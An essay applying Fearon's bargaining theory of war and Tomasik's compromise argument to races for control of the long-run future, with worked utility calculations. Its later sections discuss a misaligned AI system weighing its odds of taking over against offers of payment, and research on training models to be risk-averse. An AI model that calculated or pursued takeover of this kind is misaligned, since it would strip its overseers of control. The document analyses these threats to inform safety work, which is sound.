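# When negotiated shares beat a winner-take-all gamble for control of the future

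## The choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble for everything

A winner-take-all contest for the long-run future is a fight or race that leaves one party in control of all the future's resources and the others with none. In a negotiated share, the parties call off the contest before anyone knows who would win and divide the resources, or control over them. Some writers have argued that parties with different values should each prefer the share based on their own values, even if they don't care what the others want. The reasoning comes from the study of war. The political scientist James Fearon developed it for states in dispute in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and the essayist Brian Tomasik extended it to factions competing for the whole future in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013).

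The simplest case has two contenders, which can be states, companies, factions or AI systems, each with some chance of winning sole control. Each has a value system, meaning a ranking of how the future's resources should be used. In Tomasik's example, deep ecologists and animal welfarists are racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at least as capable as the most competent people at most intellectual tasks. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. The animal welfarists want to end the suffering in those ecosystems, even if that means losing most wild habitat. The winner will impose its values on every region of space it can reach. Each group has a 50% chance of winning, and they can either finish the race or reach a settlement first.

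### Why one party might win everything

No empire has come close to ruling the whole world, let alone fixing its future for good. Writers on advanced AI take the possibility seriously because of how fast the leader might pull ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen. AI systems already do a good deal of the engineering that goes into new AI systems. If better systems speed up the making of still better ones, progress could feed on itself (an "intelligence explosion") and pass quickly from AGI to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human. Such systems could also copy themselves, so whoever held them would have many of them. A state that got there slightly ahead of its rivals might then gain a decisive advantage, and some writers conclude that it could take over the world.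 The paper, which argues against racing, also reports doubts that even brilliant ideas could skip procurement and production, and that a lead would survive espionage.

Politicians already talk as if someone could win the whole future. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission for a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Such talk is poor evidence that anyone could win everything, but contenders who believe it may race anyway. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race in 2013 in *Racing to the precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. More teams, or more enmity between them, can make disaster more likely.

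Estimates of the chance of a takeover are rough. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. The figure combines guesses with a simple model whose inputs are also guesses. Most of it involves a head of government, either an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI or an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) is more worried about a company takeover. She argues that the leading company could gain unprecedented power, particularly after an intelligence explosion, even though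 the top few companies are now within months of one another.

In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the central fact of the nuclear age, that a state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Even if AGI produced a near-perfect missile defence, a threatened state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. The Institute for Law & AI has published a similar argument that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence standing, the winner of the race will not rule the world. Fearon admits that he has no good answer to a system able to brainwash or extort a rival's leaders. A faction that seized power inside a nuclear state would also have no foreign arsenal to overcome at that stage. But if Fearon is right,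 the state that came first would gain large advantages while its main rivals kept their territory, so the gamble would be for less than everything.

### Shares, odds, values and costs

Four symbols are enough to compare the gamble with the share. Let *p* be a contender's chance of winning the contest; with two contenders, the other's chance is 1 − *p*. Let *s* be a share of the future's resources, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The function *u*(*s*) is the value of that share to the contender that holds it, with *u*(1) = 1 for total victory and *u*(0) = 0 for total loss. These endpoints are only a choice of units. Let *c* be the value a contender loses by fighting, whether or not it wins, in the same units as *u*. The contest destroys this value, so no contender receives it.

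A contender that fights gets 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and loses *c* either way, so fighting is worth *p* − *c* to it. A guaranteed share *s* is worth *u*(*s*). The contender should take the share if *u*(*s*) is greater than *p* − *c*.

The value of *c* is a fraction of the gap between total victory and total loss, so the same physical damage counts for less when the prize is greater. Conversely, Fearon notes that two states with little to gain from beating each other have a large *c* even if neither expects much destruction. With the whole future at stake, a war that ruined several countries might mean only a small *c* for a contender that cares mainly about what happens in distant galaxies.

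The shape of *u* matters as much as the odds. Under diminishing returns, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, so the graph of *u* flattens as it rises (it is concave). Someone who wants only a long, comfortable life is an extreme case, since a tiny part of the available resources would be enough. When values are linear in resources, each further unit adds the same amount, *u*(*s*) = *s*, and the graph is a straight line. Under increasing returns, each further unit adds more than the one before, so the graph steepens (it is convex).

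How a contender values additional resources determines its attitude to risk. Given a choice between half the resources for certain and an even chance of all or nothing, a contender with diminishing returns takes the half, and economists call it risk-averse. One with linear values is indifferent, and one with increasing returns takes the gamble.

### Expected gains and later regrets

Contenders compare *u*(*s*) with *p* − *c* before the contest. Ex ante dominance means that every contender, before anyone knows the outcome, expects to do better under the agreement than in the contest. Some may still regret the agreement afterwards. If the ecologists and the welfarists settle, and it later emerges that the ecologists' AI project was a week from success, the ecologists may well regret the deal, because they could have had everything. That would not show that they chose badly, just as buying fire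 insurance is not a mistake merely because the house never burns down.

For no possible winner to regret an agreement, each contender's share would have to be worth more than 1 − *c*, the value of winning minus the value lost by fighting. Two contenders with linear values cannot both hold such a share unless their combined losses from fighting exceed the value of the whole prize. Ex ante dominance is the weaker standard, and the one a contender can use when it has to decide.

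The opportunity for a deal can also disappear as one contender pulls ahead. As its chance of winning approaches certainty, the smallest share it will accept approaches everything, minus what it would lose by fighting on to win. A deal that both sides would have signed at even odds can be unacceptable to the stronger side a year later.

Fearon draws a related distinction between judging war after the event (ex post) and before it (ex ante). War is wasteful ex post as long as both sides lose something by fighting, because both would have been better off reaching the same final outcome without it. This is true even of small wars and of wars that the victor thought well worth fighting. Both sides know about the waste in advance, and Fearon was puzzled that they so often fail to find a bargain ex ante that would avoid it.

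### Fearon's result

Fearon showed that, under broad conditions, there is always a settlement that two rational states would both prefer to war. Many earlier scholars had thought it was easy to explain why such states fight. One explanation was that they could face a deadlock, in which no such settlement exists. Another common account held that war can be rational whenever each side expects the benefits of fighting to exceed the costs.

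The argument turns on the reservation share, *r*, the smallest guaranteed share that a contender would accept instead of the contest. It is the share whose value equals the value of fighting:

*u*(*r*) = *p* − *c*

Call the two sides Contender 1 and Contender 2, and let *p* be Contender 1's chance of winning. Contender 1's reservation share then solves *u*₁(*r*₁) = *p* − *c*₁, and Contender 2's solves *u*₂(*r*₂) = 1 − *p* − *c*₂. (If the right-hand side is negative, the contender would rather concede everything than fight, and its reservation share is 0.) A division that both prefer to the contest exists when

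*r*₁ + *r*₂ < 1

because each contender can then have its minimum with something left over to split. The bargaining range is the set of all such divisions. In terms of Contender 1's share, it runs from *r*₁ up to 1 − *r*₂.

With linear values, *u*(*s*) = *s*, so the reservation shares are *p* − *c*₁ and 1 − *p* − *c*₂, which add up to 1 − (*c*₁ + *c*₂). This sum is below 1 if either contender would lose anything by fighting. The range of acceptable shares for the first contender then runs from *p* − *c*₁ to *p* + *c*₂, and its width equals the two contenders' combined loss from fighting.

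Fearon illustrates this with money. Two players can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they can't agree, they can go to war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each player. Both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, so the first player's share can be anything between $30 and $70. This range is $40 wide because the combined cost of war is $40.

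A player who fights instead of taking an even split gives up $50 for a gamble with an expected value of $30. Fighting is therefore worse on average than splitting, even though its expected value is positive for both players, which on the conventional account would be reason enough for rational players to fight. The winner will end up with $80 and be glad to have fought, while the loser will be out $20.

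Diminishing returns can widen the range but not narrow it. A concave curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1 lies on or above the straight line between those points, so every share *s* is worth at least *s*. A share of size *p* − *c* is therefore worth at least *p* − *c*, and the reservation share is no larger than that. The two reservation shares then add up to no more than they would under linear values, which is less than 1. Fearon's proof takes a margin smaller than either side's cost of fighting and shows that both sides prefer every division within that margin of *p* to fighting. With increasing returns this argument fails, because the curve lies below the line and a share of size *p* − *c* is worth less than *p* − *c*.

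Fearon adds that if both sides are risk-averse, a bargaining range exists even when war has no costs. The following figures use the simplest example of each shape, for two similar contenders with even odds and no cost of fighting (*p* = 0.5, *c* = 0).

| Returns to resources | Value function | Reservation share of each contender | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | *u*(*s*) = √*s* | 0.25 | 0.50 |
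| Linear | *u*(*s*) = *s* | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Increasing | *u*(*s*) = *s*² | about 0.71 | about 1.41 |

Two contenders whose value rises with the square root of their share would each accept a quarter of the resources instead of an even gamble for everything, which leaves half to bargain over. Linear contenders would both accept only an even split, which they value the same as the gamble, so they have nothing to bargain over. Contenders whose value rises with the square of their share would each demand more than two thirds, so no simple split can satisfy both.

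The same comparison appears in work on whether a powerful AI system would try to seize control from people. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers a system that has even odds of a successful takeover and values each additional resource less than the last. It finds that an offer of much less than half the universe could make cooperation the better choice for that system. Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, proposes that companies train their systems to value resources in this way.

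### What Fearon assumes

Fearon lists three substantive assumptions and considers none of them particularly restrictive. One is that the contenders know each side has a single true probability of winning. Their private estimates of their own chances may still add up to more than one (mutual optimism), which can hide the bargaining range, the set of divisions both would prefer to fighting, or make it seem not to exist. But rational contenders should realise that both estimates cannot be right, so some such division must exist.

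He also assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, so each likes a half share at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. He argues that a leader who preferred the gamble would be like a compulsive gambler, willing to accept a series of bets whose expected result is the elimination of the state and the regime. He allows that Hitler may be an exception. His defence of this assumption is weaker for a contest over the long-run future than for ordinary wars, because it depends on repeated bets. A contender that stakes everything on a single, final contest does not face the gradual losses that ruin a compulsive gambler.

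Finally, the prize must be divisible, so that the contenders can always find a settlement between their reservation shares. Fearon grants that some prizes, such as a throne, look indivisible, but points out that side payments, links to other issues or a lottery could in principle make most of them divisible.

Fearon also simplifies by treating each state as a single actor that both enjoys the winnings and bears the costs. He knows that leaders often enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, and he considers this very important in practice, but he sets it aside. For a head of government or a company chief seeking sole control, the personal *c* might be far smaller than the damage done.

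### The claim as a list of premises

With these pieces in place, the claim of ex ante dominance for any number of contenders runs as follows.

1. Each contender has some chance of winning sole control. The chances add up to 1, and the contenders agree on them.
2. The contest is winner-take-all. Its outcome is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to each loser, less each one's cost of fighting.
3. Each contender ranks its options by the expected value of its own *u*.
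4. The contenders can divide the resources, or control over them, in any proportion.
5. No contender has increasing returns.
6. At least one contender bears a cost from fighting or has diminishing returns.
7. The agreement costs nothing to make, and each contender receives the share that it agreed to.

Therefore some division gives every contender a higher expected value than the contest does.

Without premise 6, each contender's reservation share equals its chance of winning. These shares add up to exactly 1, so the only division everyone would accept is no better than the gamble. If even one contender has something to lose or has diminishing returns, its reservation share is lower, which frees resources that can make everyone better off.

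The premises are sufficient together, but some of them are stronger than they need to be. Even with increasing returns of the kind in the table (*u*(*s*) = *s*²), two contenders do better with an even split than with the contest if fighting lowers each one's expected utility by 0.3, because their reservation shares then fall to about 0.45.

The conclusion also establishes only that a better agreement exists, and contenders can still fail to reach it. Tomasik asks why two evenly matched bull seals fight over a harem of 100 cows when they could take 50 each and avoid injury. For states, Fearon gives two main answers. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, and a side may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both answers to competition over superintelligence and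 concludes that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops it.

The premises also don't make the division fair, because reservation shares depend on each side's odds of winning, and those odds depend on power. If one contender has a 90% chance of winning, values are linear and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, then the weaker contender can hope for at most 15% of the resources and may get barely more than 5%, however good its cause. Tomasik accepts this with some discomfort and calls it "might makes right". Threats make this worse. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a party that extorts concessions by committing itself to do things the other side abhors. The victim may do better by conceding than by refusing, but still be worse off than if the other party had never existed.

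People outside the contest have even less protection. A group with no chance of winning has no reservation share, so the contenders could divide everything between themselves and the argument's premises would still hold. Outsiders might benefit greatly from avoiding a war and still get nothing from the settlement. Forethought also raises the concern that the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct moral view.

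### From war to the long-run future

Tomasik applied Fearon's reasoning about territory and thrones to control of everything that humanity or its successors might ever reach. In his example, ecologists and welfarists each value total victory at 100 and total defeat at 0, so a race at even odds is worth 50 to each. Under the settlement he describes, the welfarists eliminate 60% of the suffering wild animals, but choose the ones that matter least to the ecologists, such as insects on which no large animal depends. They keep some copies of everything to preserve diversity, and supply lifelike robot animals and simulations that do not suffer. The ecologists might rate this about 60% as good as complete victory. Each side would then have 60 for certain instead of a gamble worth 50.

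Tomasik's calculation does not include any losses from fighting. In Fearon's example, the players can never share more than the $100 on the table, and the gain from agreement is the $40 they do not burn. Tomasik's two sides get 60 each, for a total of 120, while outright victory for either would have produced 100. The total is higher because the two sides have different priorities. Each can satisfy its most important concerns first, and what one side cares about most is often something the other can give up with little loss. Dividing the future this way can be better for both sides than an even gamble, even if the race itself would be quick, safe and free.

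Tomasik cites Fearon for the view that two states with perfect information should always prefer negotiation, with each side getting a share roughly equal to its probability of winning. This goes slightly beyond what Fearon proved, because that split is only one of many within his bargaining range.

Tomasik acknowledges that his essay draws heavily on the ideas of Carl Shulman, who developed the 2013 race model with two co-authors, and he credits Shulman with pointing out that risk aversion encourages cooperation. Tomasik likens the effect to insurance. A risk-averse party gains from the removal of uncertainty, and in exchange it can give up resources that a less cautious party wants more. He also saw that such bargains are harder in this setting than in the markets and legal systems where people usually make them, because once one faction controls everything within reach, no opponent is left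 to hold it to its word.

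## Diminishing returns to resources

A guaranteed half of the resources is worth more to a contender with diminishing returns than an even chance of everything, because the gamble risks the first half to win the second, which is worth less. The same reasoning applies at other odds. A contender with a 20% chance of winning everything would hold a fifth of the resources on average, but a guaranteed fifth is worth more to it because the first fifth adds more value than each later one. The guaranteed share's advantage depends on how quickly the contender's returns diminish.

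### How small a share would do

Suppose again that *u*(*s*) = √*s*, fighting causes no losses, and two contenders have even odds of winning. Half the resources are worth 0.71 as much as total victory, and the other half adds only 0.29. A guaranteed quarter of the resources is worth as much to each contender as fighting, so half the resources are surplus.

If the odds are 80/20, the stronger contender's reservation share solves √*r* = 0.8, which gives 64%. The weaker one's solves √*r* = 0.2, which gives 4%, leaving a surplus of 32%. If they divide the resources in line with the odds, the stronger side gets a certain value of 0.89 instead of a gamble worth 0.8, and the weaker side gets 0.45 instead of 0.2. The weaker side more than doubles its expected value, while the stronger side gains about 12%. With this curve, a contender with probability *p* of winning always has a reservation share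 of *p*², and the surplus is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The surplus therefore shrinks as the odds become more lopsided, falling below 2% at 99 to 1.

The square root bends rather gently. A logarithmic curve can bend much more:

*u*(*s*) = ln(1 + *ks*) / ln(1 + *k*)

*k* can be read as the size of the prize relative to what the contender already has and would keep even if it lost. With *k* = 1,000,000, winning everything would make the contender about a million times richer, which is six tenfold increases. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase adds the same value, here a sixth of the total. A 50% chance of winning everything is therefore worth three tenfold increases, so the contender would accept a guaranteed share that made it a thousand times richer, or about 0.1% of the prize. If two such contenders each received that minimum, 99.8% of the prize would be left to bargain over. An even split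 of the whole prize would give each of them 95% of the value of total victory.

The value of a million is only illustrative. Nobody has measured *k* for any contender, and the reservation share is sensitive to it. At even odds, the share is about 3% if *k* is 1,000 and one millionth if *k* is a trillion.

| Chance of winning | Reservation share, square root | Reservation share, logarithm (*k* = 1,000,000) |
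|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.0015% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 64% | 6.3% |
| 90% | 81% | 25% |
| 99% | 98% | 87% |

Even the sharper curve, logarithmic utility, does little to make a negotiated share attractive when one side is nearly sure to win. A contender with logarithmic utility and a 90% chance of winning would settle for a quarter of all resources, but at 99% it would require 87%.

### Wants that a small share can satisfy

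Returns could plausibly diminish this sharply for contenders whose main wants have a natural limit. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people would much rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of power over none. The expected number of lives is one in both cases. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or when, so the paper argues that most people would gain from an insurance-like scheme that shared some of the proceeds, and from an arrangement that left individuals in control of their own lives.

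The paper calls a value resource-satiable if a limited amount of resources can satisfy it. Its main example is a guaranteed income. Suppose the world economy grew until 5% of its output could pay everyone alive $40,000 a year and also provide futuristic healthcare and entertainment. For a population of 7.6 billion, that would take a world economy of about $6 quadrillion, which is about 75 times its size in 2017 (or 50 times, adjusting for price differences between countries). Reaching that size would take only about six doublings. A planner who cares only slightly about the poor might refuse to give up a large part of today's output for them, but would find it much easier to give up a twentieth of an economy that rich.

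Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a world of such abundance, average generosity would matter less than making sure that generosity never falls to zero. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. If a super-rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life with 0.1% of its output, going from 0% to 0.1% would make an enormous difference, while going from 1% to 10% might hardly matter. They apply the term only to values that meet little objection apart from the resources they require. A wish to see an enemy suffer might take few resources to satisfy, but a rival could have good reason to refuse it anyway.

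A magnanimous winner would also change the contest. Suppose a contender with the logarithmic curve above could count on whoever won to leave it a thousandth of everything. Losing would then be worth 0.5 to it instead of 0, and an even gamble would be worth 0.75, so it would hold out for about 3% instead of 0.1%. The bargaining range would still be very wide, though the contender would have less to fear from fighting. But this generosity depends on the winner's character. Another way to secure it, which Bostrom and colleagues mention, is to give many actors with different values some real influence over the future, as negotiated shares would.

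Tomasik gives a more extreme example, an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself, or perhaps five or ten as backups. Even if she would like more, each further copy matters less to her. If winning is worth 1 to her, a compromise is therefore worth close to the probability that it goes through. If she had one chance in a million of winning the contest, and a deal that included her had an even chance of holding, the deal would be worth about 500,000 times as much to her as the fight. Tomasik suggests that egoists could band together to avoid the burden of negotiating separately, as in a group insurance plan where more powerful members get better coverage.

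His comparison with insurance also shows that both sides can gain from a deal when only one is risk-averse. An insurance company is roughly indifferent to a gain or loss of a few million dollars, but its customers are not, so they pay it to take on their risk. Suppose a contender with linear values, which wants as many galaxies as possible, faces one with the logarithmic curve, which wants only a long and comfortable life. At even odds, the first needs at least half of the prize to accept a deal and the second needs only 0.1%, which leaves 49.9% to bargain over. The linear contender could therefore get almost the whole prize for certain, instead of a 50% chance of winning it.

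Tomasik thinks risk aversion may partly explain why people compromise as much as they do, and Forethought considers it a plausible reason why people so rarely try to take over the world. It is hard to tell how much risk aversion explains, since almost nobody has had a serious chance of succeeding at a takeover.

### When the prize grows

Eric Drexler, a writer on advanced technology, makes a related argument in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He imagines two actors dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that one's gain is the other's loss. If the stock grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong motive to grab 90% of the total. If it grows a thousandfold, a share of either 50% or 90% would transform an actor's position. Relative to where the actors start, the difference between those shares is small compared with the difference between a large share and none of the growth, so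 securing a good share becomes more important than enlarging it.

This does not follow from logarithmic value alone, because on a logarithmic scale, moving from 50% to 90% of the total adds the same value however large the total is. Drexler acknowledges the problem in a note, pointing out that someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care far more about doubling that income than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million, although a logarithmic formula treats the two doublings as equal. He takes this as a sign that one fixed formula cannot describe how people see such choices across so wide a range of wealth.

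Drexler's conclusion holds without this claim about psychology as long as grabbing is risky. Suppose both actors start with equal holdings and value resources logarithmically, and a failed grab leaves the grabber with only its current holdings. If the total stock grows by half, trying for 90% of it is better than accepting an equal split when the chance of success is above 41%. If the stock grows a thousandfold, that threshold rises to 92%. The extra gain from a successful grab is the same in both cases, but the grabber risks losing far more in the richer world. Drexler adds that a conflict could also destroy a great deal, perhaps the whole world, which would raise the required chance of success further.

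### Paying an AI system not to take over

Contenders mostly cannot change one another's values, but developers may have some say in how quickly an AI system's returns to resources diminish. Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, which suggests that they would come into conflict with people. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that a system unsure of winning would compare what it expected from cooperation with what it expected from aggression, including the chance of failure. He added that if people could not make such systems reliably safe, they might still build ones whose demand for resources was easy to satisfy. They could also make credible commitments that narrowed the gap in value, for the AI, between cooperating and winning a conflict.

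A year later, Shulman went further in a conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*. He argued that, with a narrow class of exceptions, many different goals would make a system risk-averse about resources. Such a system would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it was very likely to win, and its designers could widen the range of acceptable offers by making it more risk-averse still. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a recent version of the 2010 idea. It proposes that developers give AI systems the cheap things they turn out to want, partly because the systems would then have less to gain by disempowering their developers.

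Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (June 2026), gives figures for the proposal. They consider a misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, that thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the system is indifferent to risk and its goals are linear in resources, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it is certain they will keep their promise. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will, the offer has to exceed 98% of the universe.

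Now suppose that the system values its wealth *w*, in dollars, by the formula

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

This curve rises quickly and then flattens just below 1. At $394 it reaches 0.98, so the rest of the universe could add only 0.02. Rebellion gives the system an even chance of a value close to 1, so it is worth about 0.5. If the system expects a 51% chance of being paid *x* dollars, the offer is worth 0.51 × (1 − *e*^(−0.01*x*)), which passes 0.5 when *x* is a little over $393. Forethought puts the price at about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, that is about ten cents a day. If the system were certain of payment, about $70 would be enough.

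Paying a much less risk-averse system would still be affordable. Forethought repeats the calculation with a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01. This system is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, so for small sums it behaves much like a risk-neutral one. It would give up an even chance at the universe for about $3.94 million, again with a 51% chance of payment. That is roughly $1,000 a day, much less than a day of superintelligent work would be worth.

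The effect of a larger prize depends on the curve. A contender with square-root values and even odds wants a quarter of the prize, whatever its size. For a logarithmic contender, the price in dollars rises with the square root of the prize, so the share it wants falls. With Forethought's curve, the price in dollars barely changes because the value of winning can never exceed 1. Forethought recommends a curve with such a ceiling because, without one, a large enough prize would tempt the system to gamble however poor its odds.

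The ceiling doesn't help if the system is more confident of winning than of being paid. If it sees a 60% chance of a successful takeover and a 51% chance of payment, no sum is large enough. Forethought accepts that such deals may not work with extremely powerful systems, and hopes they will work with earlier, weaker systems. Too much risk aversion can also prevent cooperation. A system with a far higher coefficient of risk aversion would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

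It is also unclear whether developers can produce the right curve. They can train a system on small gambles, but they cannot safely train it on real gambles with the universe at stake. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously at low stakes. According to Forethought, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly to astronomically high stakes. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character, including Forethought's formula, and trained four models to behave like that character. An agent that follows the formula exactly would swap a 50% chance of $100 for a guaranteed $39 but not for $37.

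The two Gemma models took on the character almost as fully as when they were given the description directly, while the two Qwen models took on much less of it. The larger Gemma model became too cautious in tests close to the point of indifference. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but only weakly to lives saved or to another person's money. This matters for deals because a system that is cautious with money may take more risks in pursuing its ultimate goals. The stakes were hypothetical, so the tests are weak evidence about what a system would do with a real chance to take over.

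Without such training, the trend in 2026 is away from risk aversion. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens, well below its average of 10, while GPT-5.6 chose the option with the higher average. Most of the newest models they tested behaved similarly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to gamble at all. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how a model would act with real power. Still, the findings give little support to Shulman's hope that risk aversion will emerge from almost any set of goals, and suggest that developers who want it will have to train for it.

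### Galaxies, status and security

Most of the evidence that returns diminish comes from choices about ordinary sums, such as how much people pay to insure a house. Bostrom and colleagues say only that values could be nearly maxed out "over reasonable expenditure brackets". A contest for the long-run future involves resources far outside any such bracket. They cite estimates that between 10^18 and 10^20 stars are within reach. People's reluctance to gamble with ordinary sums doesn't show how much they would value a second galaxy.

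Many contenders probably have wants of both kinds. Someone might want a good life for herself and her friends, which would take a negligible part of the resources, and beyond that as many flourishing people as possible, which could use up everything. Let *a* be the part of the value of total victory that comes from the easily satisfied wants, and let the rest of the value rise linearly with her share. At even odds, her reservation share is then about (0.5 − *a*)/(1 − *a*). If *a* is one half, she will accept almost nothing. If it is a tenth, she needs at least 44%, and two contenders like her have only 11% of the resources to bargain over. If it is a thousandth, they have 0.1%. Nearly everyone has some wants that a small share would satisfy, but these leave much to bargain over only if they weigh heavily against everything else the contender could do with the whole future. They may weigh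 less once a contender is rich enough to have met them.

Diminishing returns can even favour fighting, because they make a contender care most about the worst outcomes, and sole control may look like the surest protection against them. Forethought considers a risk-averse system that faces a 20% risk of a catastrophe, which a successful takeover would prevent. Attempting a takeover at even odds would cut the risk to 10%. Forethought finds that the system would still cooperate if it could use its payment to soften the catastrophe. With a 51% chance of payment, its risk of a catastrophe it could not soften is 9.8%, slightly below the 10% it would face by rebelling. This advantage disappears if the chance of payment falls to 50%. The example also assumes that a few hundred dollars can make a disaster less bad. If a contender feared that its rival would fill distant galaxies with suffering, a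 small share might not help at all.

Some wants, often including status, depend on relative shares, so increasing total resources does little to satisfy them. If two contenders each care only about having more than the other, no division can satisfy both. Drexler thinks that great abundance would soften rivalry over status somewhat, since everyone could live very well even if large gaps in wealth remained. He is less hopeful about the desire for power over others, which he calls problematic. This desire is also an awkward exception to the example of power over ten lives, since the people most likely to compete for control of the world may be the ones who would take the gamble.

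Contenders must also be able to defend their shares. A contender might need only 0.1% of the resources to do everything it wants, but that is little use if the holder of the other 99.9% can take it away. Drexler says a stable defence is possible even when holdings are very unequal, though he leaves the detailed argument for elsewhere. If he is wrong, each contender needs some minimum share to defend itself, and it cannot safely accept less, however quickly its returns diminish. Two contenders that each need a third of the resources could still bargain over the remaining third. Three such contenders would have nothing left to bargain over, and four could not all be safe.

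A large share may also help its holder seize the rest. Forethought gives this as one reason not to buy off a risk-neutral AI system with half the universe. A system that accepts ten cents a day gains almost no power from the payment, so people can safely make the offer. But the payment also would not help the system defend itself if people later decided to stop paying.

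## Values linear in resources, and indifference to risk

Diminishing returns make a guaranteed share more attractive than a gamble with the same expected share, while linear values leave a contender indifferent between them. If *u*(*s*) = *s* and neither side loses anything by fighting, each contender's reservation share equals its chance of winning. These shares add up to 1, so the bargaining range is a single division, which neither side prefers to the contest.

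Tomasik illustrates this with two imaginary agents, one that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and one that wants only to make staples. The paperclip maximiser has twice as much power, so a compromise in proportion to power would give it two thirds of the resources and the staple maximiser one third. If there is enough metal for 900 tonnes of either product, the compromise guarantees 600 tonnes of paperclips. A winner-take-all gamble would give the paperclip maximiser a two-thirds chance of making 900 tonnes and a one-third chance of making none, which also averages 600. The staple maximiser can expect 300 tonnes either way, so neither agent gains by compromising.

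No other division would satisfy both maximisers. If the paperclip maximiser got 60% of the metal, it would have 540 tonnes and would rather fight. If its share were 70%, the staple maximiser would get only 270 tonnes and would rather fight. The same is true with more contenders of this kind.

A small loss or risk would break the tie. If negotiating used up 1% of the metal, both would do better by fighting. If the paperclip maximiser saw a 5% chance that the deal would collapse and leave it with nothing, the promised 600 tonnes would be worth only 570 to it. But if fighting destroyed even a little of the metal, both would do better by settling.

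### Hating a rival's projects

If a contender's loathing of its rival's plans is linear in the resources devoted to them, it gives the contender no net reason to fight or to settle. Fighting could stop those plans entirely, while settling would keep them from ever filling the whole universe, and these two considerations cancel out.

Suppose that each unit of resources counts as +1 when the contender holds it and as −*k* when the rival does. A guaranteed share of size *p* leaves the rival with 1 − *p*, so it is worth

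*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

The contest gives a chance *p* of +1 and a chance 1 − *p* of −*k*, so it averages *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), the same as the split. If the paperclip maximiser considers a staple three times as bad as a paperclip is good, the split is worth 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3. The contest is also worth −1/3, because the maximiser's hatred of staples lowers the value of both options by the same amount.

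The same holds for a contender whose only aim is to prevent what its rival would do. Tomasik expects negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, to be fairly easy to satisfy, because they would need only some computing power to work out how to reduce it. But if they expect every galaxy a rival controls to contain the same amount of suffering, the harm they want to prevent grows in proportion to the rival's share. Simply dividing the territory is then no better for them than the gamble, unless the deal also restricts what the rival may do with its part.

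Hatred does affect other choices. It widens the gap in value between victory and defeat from 1 to 1 + *k*, so any given loss from fighting matters less by comparison. It can also make the contender prefer destroying all the resources to either the split or the gamble. If an outcome where nobody holds anything is worth 0, this happens once *k* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 2 for the paperclip maximiser.

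### Linear and bounded moral views

Some serious moral views are linear in resources. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing. Without discounting, a happy life counts the same whenever and wherever someone lives it, so a second galaxy full of happy people is as valuable as the first. MacAskill (2025), in the essay series *Better Futures*, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, treats total utilitarianism as the standard example of a linear view and puts the number of galaxies within reach at 20 billion. On a linear view, an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value.

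Discounting future wellbeing would change this. If wellbeing counted for 0.1% less with each year of delay, anything a million years away would count for practically nothing, and so would any galaxy that took that long to reach. A contender with such values could get nearly everything it wanted from nearby resources.

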